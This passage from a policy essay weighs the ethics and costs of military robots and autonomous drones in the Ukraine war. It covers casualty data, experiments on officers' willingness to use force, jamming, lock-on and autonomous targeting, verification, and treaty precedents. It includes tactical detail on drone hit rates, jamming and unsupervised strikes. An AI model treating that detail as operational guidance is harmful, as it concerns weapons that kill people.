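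This is also a problem for campaigns that focus on autonomy. Human Rights Watch and two other groups warned in November 2026 that autonomous weapons could lead to unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks. They may be right, but remotely operated drones can already be used to kill unlawfully. In principle, an autonomous drone that attacked only tanks would be safer for a cyclist than a drone steered by someone who wanted to kill him, but an army that tolerates attacks on cyclists is unlikely to impose that limit.

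We can't tell from the UN figures whether drone operators are less careful than infantry or artillery crews. Both armies now fly so many drones that casualties could rise even if operators became more careful on each flight. Some drone attacks also replace shelling that might have hit other civilians. But total civilian casualties have also risen. In the first half of 2026, UN Ukraine counted 1,396 civilians killed and 7,978 injured by all weapons, 37% more casualties than in the same period of 2025. Long-range missiles and drones were the largest cause in May and June, so short-range drones can explain only part of the increase.

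These objections don't apply to a robotic trolley that carries water to a trench. Supply robots and attack drones both keep soldiers out of danger, but only attack drones are built to kill people. Fewer deaths among a side's own soldiers are therefore much more likely to mean fewer deaths overall when the robots are used for supply or rescue than when they are armed.

### Whether governments use force more readily

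The risk of losing soldiers helps deter governments from going to war. If robots remove that risk, leaders may fight over issues they would otherwise have negotiated about or ignored.

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a monograph for the US Army War College, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke describe testing part of this argument in 2015 with more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each participant read a mock news story about an American plan to use force in Yemen. The story had 12 versions, each combining drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops with one of four goals, such as fighting terrorists or stopping mass killings. About 300 people read each version.

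Participants supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four goals. They also supported drone strikes more than strikes by piloted aircraft, except when the goal was humanitarian. But the differences were fairly small. Average support for drone strikes was just below "somewhat approve" on a four-point scale, and support for the other methods was slightly lower. The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women.

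Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but probably couldn't make an unpopular war popular. Part of even this modest effect may come from the wording of the stories rather than from the drones. The drone stories said explicitly that no American personnel would be at risk, while the ground-troop stories left readers to imagine the danger to the troops.

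The public doesn't order strikes, so the views of officers may matter more. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, asked 78 American military officers whether they would recommend attacking a chemical weapons plant in a hostile state. He told all of them that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the force. The only difference was which force would go:

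| Force | Officers who would launch | Members of the public who would launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% (2 of 25) | 61% (62 of 102) |
| Crewed bomber | 31% (8 of 26) | 52% (50 of 96) |
| Drone | 63% (17 of 27) | 57% (60 of 105) |

The officers were almost eight times as likely to recommend the attack with a drone as with ground troops. The groups were small, but the confidence interval for the drone group, about 43% to 80%, is well above the interval for ground troops, which ends at 28%. A third of the officers in the drone group explained their answers by saying that a drone posed little or no risk to American forces. But among the 303 members of the public, the type of force made no statistically significant difference.

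The experiment is decent evidence that removing the risk to soldiers makes officers more willing to use force, but these answers don't show that the officers were reckless. If destroying the plant would save many lives, it can be sensible to use a drone but wrong to send a squad that has an even chance of being attacked. Using force also has consequences when nobody on one's own side is in danger, and some officers worried that a failed attack would provoke the chemical attack they wanted to prevent.

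### What happens when someone shoots down a drone

The best reply to this objection is that drones may make confrontations more common but less likely to escalate. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a drone, apparently Russian, that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later and a pilot died, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposed sanctions.

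Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed plane. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams, and for the other three it was a crewed plane whose four occupants had all died.

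None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever aircraft they had lost, the chance that those three would all have received the crewed version is 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven. The result is unlikely to be luck, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

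The discussions suggest why the teams behaved differently. People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" His team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The teams that lost drones still proposed diplomatic protests, shows of force and armed escorts for later flights, because they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

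In a survey, 158 officers also wanted a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. But neither test showed what the other country would do next. Lin-Greenberg also notes that leaders might shoot down drones more readily if they expected little retaliation, and says he found this in another war game.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a country flies 10 crewed missions a year near a rival's border, the rival shoots down 1 in 10, and half of these losses lead to strikes. That averages 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 strikes a year. If the country flies 30 drone missions instead, and only 1 loss in 10 leads to strikes, the average falls to 30 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3. But if the rival is also more willing to shoot at drones, and shoots down 2 in 10, the average rises to 0.6, slightly more than with crewed missions. These numbers are invented,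 and nobody knows the real ones.

Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution*, makes a similarly mixed case. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he thinks drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations, but that the resulting confrontations don't necessarily escalate. He warns of a "moral hazard", since leaders who think drones are cheap may start more confrontations, and he denies that drones prevent war. His argument is mainly about crises short of war, so it offers little reassurance about a war that has already started.

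### When both sides have robots

Once a war has started, commanders also decide how often to attack, and robots may change those decisions. Suppose two armies fight 10 battles a year and each loses 100 soldiers per battle, so 10 × 200 = 2,000 soldiers die each year. Both armies then replace some of their soldiers with robots, which halves each side's losses to 50 per battle. If the number of battles stays the same, 1,000 soldiers die each year instead of 2,000.

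If robots halve the number of soldiers killed per battle from 200 to 100, but the number of battles triples from 10 to 30 because attacking puts fewer soldiers at risk, total deaths rise from 2,000 to 3,000. These numbers are illustrative, and no study seems to have measured how robots change the number of battles.

The increase in deaths is larger when civilians are counted. If each battle also kills 20 civilians, and robots do nothing to protect them, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 600. The combined total rises by about 64%, from 2,200 to 3,600.

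More generally, if robots cut deaths per battle by a fraction f, total deaths rise only if the number of battles grows by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − f).

If robots cut deaths per battle by 50%, armies would have to fight twice as many battles for total deaths to stay the same. If robots cut them by 90%, armies would have to fight ten times as many, which seems much less likely. Robots are therefore most likely to reduce total deaths if they replace nearly everyone on the battlefield, including the enemy's soldiers. If an army replaces only some of its own attackers, a much smaller increase in the number of battles would cancel the benefit.

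Robots may lead armies to attack more often. The Ukrainian unit that carried out 164 robot assaults would probably have launched far fewer if it had needed to use scarce infantry. An army may be willing to lose a few robots in an attack that kills defenders, even when it would not have been willing to lose 14 soldiers. But robots can also help defenders, and if attacks regularly fail, commanders may launch fewer of them. Production also limits the number of robot attacks, because an army can't keep attacking with machines it can't replace.

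Enemies will also look for other ways to kill people. If an army keeps its operators in cellars, the enemy has a strong incentive to find the cellars. It may also attack the mechanics who repair the robots or the factories that build them, which employ civilians. Gartzke, in *Blood and robots*, asks whether war will become "costless" in human terms as machines replace people, or will still require human sacrifice. If governments give up only when they can't bear more deaths, destroying their robots may not end the war, and the enemy may attack places where there are people instead.

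That outcome isn't inevitable, because a government might also give up when it runs out of money or machines, just as armies have sometimes surrendered after running out of ammunition. The danger is greatest when robots remove soldiers from the fighting without changing what it takes to win.

### One soldier and one civilian

Suppose a gunman is firing from a house where a civilian is hiding in the back room. A commander has two ways to stop the gunman, both certain to work. If she sends in a soldier, the soldier has a 1 in 10 chance of dying, and the civilian will be safe. If she sends in a robot carrying explosives, the soldier will be safe, but the civilian has a 1 in 10 chance of dying.

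The expected number of deaths, not counting the gunman's, is 0.1 either way. Using the robot shifts the risk from the soldier to other people without reducing it, so the choice depends on whether it matters who bears the risk.

International humanitarian law probably permits both options. The gunman is a lawful target, and the commander isn't aiming at the civilian. She must take feasible precautions, and the harm she expects to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. But the law sets no ratio for weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and lawyers disagree about how much weight a commander may give her soldiers' safety when she decides which precautions are feasible.

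The philosopher Michael Walzer would probably send the soldier. He writes, in a passage Shaw quotes, that "if saving civilian lives means risking soldiers' lives, that risk must be accepted." He thinks the commander must make a positive effort to prevent the civilian's death, and that merely not intending it isn't enough. But Walzer also limits the risks soldiers must take, and he might accept the robot if the soldier had a 9 in 10 chance of dying.

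The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) takes the opposite view. It argues that always putting soldiers' lives second denies their right to life and releases the state from its duty to protect all its citizens. On this view, the commander may send the robot because she doesn't have to choose the soldier's death over an equal risk to the civilian.

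The argument from citizenship is strongest when the civilian is a foreigner. If a Ukrainian commander is clearing a house in a Ukrainian town, the state has to protect both the soldier and the civilian as citizens, so citizenship gives her no reason to prefer the soldier. She would need another reason, such as that the army can't win without him. Walzer's view avoids this difficulty because it gives soldiers a duty to take risks for civilians on either side.

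The answer also depends on the odds. If the robot's charge is small and the civilian's chance of dying is only 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10 for the soldier, using the robot cuts expected deaths by nine-tenths, and even Walzer's limit on what soldiers must risk might allow it. If ten civilians are in the back room and each has a 1 in 10 chance of dying, the robot can be expected to kill one of them to spare the soldier that same risk. The view that soldiers have a right to life would then do much less to justify the commander's use of the robot, since the civilians have that right too.

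A robot can sometimes remove the dilemma. If the commander has time, she can first send in an unarmed robot with a camera and a loudspeaker, find out who is in the back room and tell them how to get out. If the gunman destroys it, she loses a machine and a few minutes. If she has such a robot and sends in the explosives without using it, her choice will be hard to defend on either view.

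## What the restrictions cost

A commander who sends a camera robot into a house before she sends explosives gives up a few minutes and perhaps the robot. Most restrictions on robots require people to give up more than that. Premise 4 is that the benefits people give up are worth less than the harm they avoid, and premise 5 is that governments, armies and companies can keep to the restrictions. The premises are connected because people are more likely to break a rule that makes them give up a lot.

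### Reactors, minefields and fires

Robots are most useful in places where people would get hurt, such as damaged reactors, minefields and burning buildings. These places are also hard to predict. An explosion may have filled a reactor's corridors with rubble that isn't on any plan, a fire changes a building from one minute to the next, and mines are laid to surprise people. Such places are also hard to test in, because engineers can't repeat a meltdown for each of 3,000 failure-free trials.

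Wallach and Allen's strictest wording says that no robot should ever face a choice with unpredictable consequences. That would keep robots out of the work people most want them to do. People would lose far less under a rule that covered only high-stakes settings, since many of these places are empty.

A very hazardous setting can still be low-stakes, as a military example shows. Ukraine sent seven robots to fetch a trapped soldier. Six failed, with only a machine lost each time, and the seventh brought him out. A rule allowing only reliable robots would have left him trapped.

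The risk grew when he climbed onto the seventh robot, because a strike on the way back could have killed him. In civilian work, too, a risk to the robot can become a risk to people. A robot that tips over in an empty reactor corridor damages only itself and perhaps blocks the corridor for the next one, but if it breaks a pipe, contaminated water may reach people outside.

The main drawback of a rule based on stakes is that someone has to find out whether anyone could get hurt. This is usually easy in a fenced minefield, but in a fire it may take minutes that a trapped person doesn't have. Asking how much danger the robot could add makes more sense. A slow robot that sprays water could go straight in, while one that knocks down walls should wait until somebody has checked what is behind them.

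### An army with only unarmed robots

Bidochko's figures for the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% logistics or evacuation and 2% combat, allow a rough estimate of what disarming ground robots would cost. Suppose the brigade had to take the weapons off its robots and give the combat tasks back to soldiers. If a combat task is r times as dangerous to soldiers as a supply or evacuation task, and we leave out the other 3% of tasks,

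share of protection kept = 95 / (95 + 2r).

| Danger of a combat task, compared with a supply task | Protection that soldiers keep |
|---|---|
| The same | 98% |
| 10 times | 83% |
| 50 times | 49% |

The formula assumes that soldiers would otherwise do every task, that a robot removes all the danger, that the brigade's shares are typical, and that the missing 3% doesn't matter. If the rule also prohibited the tasks in that 3%, and they were as dangerous as combat, the 83% would fall to 66%.

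The result depends mostly on r, which nobody seems to have measured. Supply work is dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites a Ukrainian serviceman who said in July 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk. It also cites an electronic warfare expert who, using data from an unnamed medical facility, attributed 70% of injuries to drone attacks along highways. But that figure includes civilians and doesn't measure the risk per trip. Supply runs could cause most of an army's injuries because there are so many of them.

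The brigade's NC13 unit assumed that a robot assault replaces about 14 soldiers, half of whom would have been killed or wounded, so each assault prevents 7 casualties. If a supply mission replaces 10 trips on foot, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a casualty, it prevents 0.1. An assault would then prevent 70 times as many casualties as a supply mission, and soldiers would keep only 40% of their protection if the robots were disarmed. If a tenth of the attackers would have been killed or wounded instead of half, the ratio would be 14 and soldiers would keep 77%. The brigade's shares alone are therefore not enough to conclude that disarming ground robots would lead to few additional casualties.

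If the army would never have launched an assault without robots, the rule would not lead to more soldiers' deaths there, but the army would lose the chance to take ground or destroy an enemy position. Defence is a harder case, because a commander who can't leave an armed robot in a trench must put soldiers there or abandon the trench.

The rule's drawbacks also depend on whether it counts the ammunition that cargo robots carry as a weapon. If it did, it would prohibit a large part of the 95%. Counting ammunition as cargo seems better because a crate of shells can't pick a target, but a robot that can deliver 250 kilograms of shells can also deliver a 250-kilogram bomb.

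Aircraft are a much bigger omission. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that drones conduct roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told the Center for European Policy Analysis that drones carry out about 70% of strikes and artillery only 10% to 15%. A rule against all armed robots, including drones, would take away most of either army's strikes.

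Older weapons could replace some armed drones. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian team flying FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft steered through video goggles. Most of the team's missions struck targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already hit. A mission cost about $500, while a mortar shell cost less than $100, and the team never hit anything beyond the range of artillery. But Jajcay left in 2025, and Volkov's unit now concentrates on targets 20 to 30 kilometres behind the front, far beyond a mortar's reach. He also says artillery ammunition is scarce.

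The restrictions would do less harm if both sides gave up armed drones. Without enemy drones over its supply routes, an army would need fewer robots to keep its soldiers alive. An army that disarmed alone would not get this benefit.

### Jamming the supervisor

Armies could keep armed robots but require a person to supervise every attack. The supervisor would need a communications link to the robot, and the enemy would have strong reason to jam it. CSIS calls this dependence on a "tether" the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems.

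By Jajcay's count, his team's sorties hit the intended target 43% of the time, and enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukraine's own jammers brought down about 3% more because nobody had warned the team. If the sorties lost to enemy jamming had instead succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been 43 / 69, or about 62%. If missions the team refused because it knew they would fail are counted as failures, the success rate was 20% to 30%.

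Software that steers the drone through its final approach can make up for much of this. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though the midpoints of those ranges differ by a factor of five. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already hit 30–50% of the time, so the software would roughly double their rate.

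These figures deserve some caution because the study draws on interviews with military officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. Going by Jajcay's numbers, defeating enemy jamming alone would not get a fairly good team to 70%, so the software must also correct some piloting errors. That is plausible because pilots face signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 64 kilometres an hour moves 36 to 53 metres.

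For 2026, there is better evidence of how widely armies use the software than of how often drones using it hit their targets. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine began using AI guidance on a large scale on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. Axe thinks this guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, has a basic form of this guidance. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

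A drone with a high hit rate can still hit the wrong things. Volkov said trees can confuse the targeting software, which also sometimes mistakes shiny puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check what it has locked onto. They can do this only while their link to the drone works.

### Cable, lock-on and no link at all

An army can often supervise its drones without losing them to jamming by connecting them to their pilots with fibre-optic cable. There is no radio signal to jam, and within the cable's reach the pilot can watch and steer until impact. But the cable can snag, and it may tangle if the drone doubles back or circles its target. In 2025, 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, and Ukraine couldn't obtain enough cable. Even so, CEPA found that fibre-optic drones dominated the battlefield while operators waited for AI targeting to improve.

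Lock-on reduces human supervision. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the link fails, so the pilot may be unable to call off the attack. At an assumed but reasonable speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 1 kilometre in 36 seconds, which is enough time for a bystander to walk up to the target. One Ukrainian module, ZIR, can lock on from 1 kilometre away and operate autonomously for up to 3 kilometres, which would take 108 seconds at the same speed.

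The pilot's choice can also be looser than it sounds. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot whose guidance software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. He said that if he set the aiming point 2 or 3 kilometres from a car, the software would adjust to the car. It seems that the pilot chooses the general area and the software selects the target. This matters much more when an ambulance is next to the intended target than when the road is empty.

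No one can supervise a drone that has no communications link. Ukrainian specialists who examined Russia's V2U drones found mobile-network modems in those intercepted in June and July 2025, but no modem or other means of external communication in those from October and November. Such a drone has no link for an enemy to jam, but its operators can't call it off either. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat and kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

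According to one report she cites, seven V2Us left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. V2Us still had modems that summer, so we can't rule out that an operator was involved. Analysts also disagree about how autonomous these drones are. In a single brief, CSIS says both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

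The best compromise is probably to let the drone do more of the flying without letting it find its own targets. VGI-9, a Ukrainian system, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through a jammed area and the pilot can take over again. CSIS says portable Russian jammers protect a radius of only about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locked on at 300 metres would be out of its pilot's control for about 11 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour, instead of 36. This wouldn't work against long-range jammers, which can cover the whole route.

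Keeping cargo robots under supervision conflicts less with their survival, since they only need to drive themselves when the link fails. Kirichenko says ground robots are also harder to jam than aerial drones.

### When a person is too slow

Armies also want autonomy because people take time to decide. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the advantage in "hyperwar" goes to the side that can process information, command forces and strike faster and on a larger scale.

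Missile defence is the strongest case. Suppose a ship's radar detects four missiles 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, approving all four takes 80 seconds, and at least one missile arrives before she has finished. Requiring separate approval could kill the crew and, as with the Phalanx, would protect hardly any civilians. It makes more sense for her to approve the whole class of targets in advance. (She should still keep friendly aircraft away, as the Patriot shootdowns show.)

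This argument doesn't apply to a drone hunting trucks. Jajcay says that in the best conditions, his team took about 15 minutes to hit a target after receiving a request. Giving a person another 15 seconds to check the target would have made the mission less than 2% longer. The target might escape in those 15 seconds, but the army could probably save more time by fixing its radios or its procedures.

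A better argument for autonomy in ordinary strikes is that people are scarce. CSIS estimates that a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. A thousand simultaneous strikes would therefore need 3,000 to 6,000 people. But software could replace the pilot and the sensor operator while the commander still approved each strike. That would reduce a crew of four to two, freeing up at least half the people that full autonomy could.

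Approval would become a bottleneck if one commander had to supervise hundreds of drones. At 15 seconds per target, she could check 240 an hour, but her attention would probably slip well before the hour was up. The army would need more commanders or fewer simultaneous attacks. Either would be a real burden, but a much smaller one than requiring a pilot for every drone.

### When the other side doesn't hold back

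A restriction puts an army at a greater disadvantage if the enemy doesn't share it. Suppose one army uses autonomous guidance and hits 75% of the time, while its opponent steers every drone by hand. To get 100 hits, the first army needs about 133 drones. Its opponent needs about 667 with ordinary pilots, who hit 15% of the time, or 250 with skilled pilots, who hit 40% of the time. An army might make up for a 2-to-1 disadvantage with better training or cable, but a 5-to-1 disadvantage could make it lose the war.

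Each army is better off using autonomous weapons whatever the other does. Yet both might prefer a war in which neither uses them, because the military balance would be about the same and fewer unsupervised weapons would be near their civilians. They can reach that outcome only if each trusts the other or can check what it is doing.

Some restrictions put an army at less of a disadvantage. Refusing to attack cyclists does not weaken it against soldiers, and limiting a drone to a small area makes little difference if scouts know where the tanks are. Hunder reports that even in a war for its survival, Ukraine says a person must make any decision to strike. Russia appears to have dropped this requirement for the V2U. Ukraine's policy is some evidence that a state can show restraint even when its enemy does not. However, Ukrainian pilots already use lock-on, so Ukraine has kept the restriction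 partly by interpreting it narrowly. At least one Ukrainian company is also working towards a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself.

CSIS also argues that a country that only deliberates will fall behind, because Russia learns from every engagement. It proposes that the United States experiment in its own training and exercises, which is compatible with quite strict limits on use. An army can find out how an autonomous drone behaves over a test range without releasing it over a town. It will learn less than it would in combat, but it will at least know what capability it gives up by restricting the drone's use.

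### Checking what the software does

States would find it easier to trust each other if inspectors could tell an autonomous weapon from a remotely operated one, but Wallach warned that the difference may be only a few lines of code. ZIR's hardware, which is about the size of a bar of soap and fits many kinds of drone, could be used in either kind of weapon.

Encryption makes inspection harder. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it from captured drones, and they would have the same reason to keep it from foreign inspectors. The software that picks the target may also run somewhere other than the drone, so inspectors could take apart every drone and still miss it. CSIS argues that the system commanding the drones should count as part of the weapon, because it may decide what they attack.

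A V2U without a modem can't have a remote supervisor, whatever its owner says, but the presence of a modem doesn't prove that someone is supervising. A state could therefore check a rule that every armed drone must carry a working link more easily than a rule that a person must use it. To check the second rule, it would need records of who approved each attack. VGI-9 already requires a PIN code before each mission to activate its targeting function, so a log of approvals seems technically feasible. An army could forge the log, but investigators could compare it with the wreckage and with video of the strike.

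### The landmine ban as a precedent

States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and many kept to it although Russia and the United States never joined. A group of states could try the same with autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks told Le Poidevin that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026).

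Such a treaty could have many members. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN committee in October, and that the Red Cross urged states to act on that call after the CCW conference in November. But states that support negotiations may not accept a ban, and a treaty without Russia or the United States would leave out two of the armies that matter most.

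The comparison is too optimistic in some ways. A mine is a physical object that a state can count and destroy in front of witnesses, and a software update can't turn other equipment into one. Armies can also replace mines with other obstacles fairly easily. An autonomous drone may be the only kind of drone that gets through heavy jamming, so giving it up would be a greater sacrifice than giving up mines.

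Several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Their departure suggests that a ban is fragile when a member borders a hostile state that isn't bound by it, and a ban on autonomous weapons would face the same problem. It doesn't make the landmine ban useless, because these states left openly instead of secretly laying mines, and a treaty that restrains an army for 20 years spares the people who would have stepped on that army's mines.

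### Four policies compared

A state could adopt any of four broad policies on military robots:

| Policy | Soldiers' risk | Civilians' risk | Monitorability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No military robots | Highest, because soldiers do every dangerous task | None from robots, but other weapons may replace them | No robots to monitor | Very poor, because armies can convert civilian machines |
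| Unarmed robots only | Lower on supply and rescue missions, but soldiers must do the fighting | Low from robots, but artillery may replace armed drones | Good, because people usually have time to stop a slow cargo robot | Fair, because inspectors can see a gun, but soldiers can quickly fit one |
| Armed but remotely operated | Low while the link works | Depends heavily on the operator's care and intentions | Good with cable, poor under jamming | Poor, because new software can replace the operator |
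| Autonomous within limits | Low, even under jamming | Depends on recognition errors and on the area and length of the mission | Poor once the link fails | Poor, though investigators can compare strikes with recorded limits |

A total ban on military robots looks like the worst option. Soldiers would again have to carry water and fetch the wounded, which robots can do with little danger to bystanders. The ban would also replace drones with crewed aircraft, and the crews might need rescuing if they were shot down. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

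Allowing only unarmed robots is much more attractive. It would be the best policy for civilians if nothing replaced the lost drone strikes, but if armies turned to shelling instead, civilians near the front might be no safer. An army that adopted the policy alone would also be at a severe disadvantage, since it would lose its armed drones while its enemy kept its own.

Choosing between remote operation and limited autonomy is harder. A careful remote operator protects civilians from the software's mistakes, but if the operator is malicious, civilians are safer with tight limits on the software. Remote operation also makes it easier to identify a person responsible for the attack, provided the army keeps records that someone outside it can see.

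An army can set a different policy for each task, though. It can leave its cargo robots unarmed, give its attack drones human pilots, and let its ships shoot down missiles automatically. It would then lose the most by restricting attack drones that fly through heavy jamming, too far away to be controlled by cable. A commander who insists on a working link there may lose most of her drones. If she lets them search for targets without one, she can't stop them when an ambulance drives into the area.
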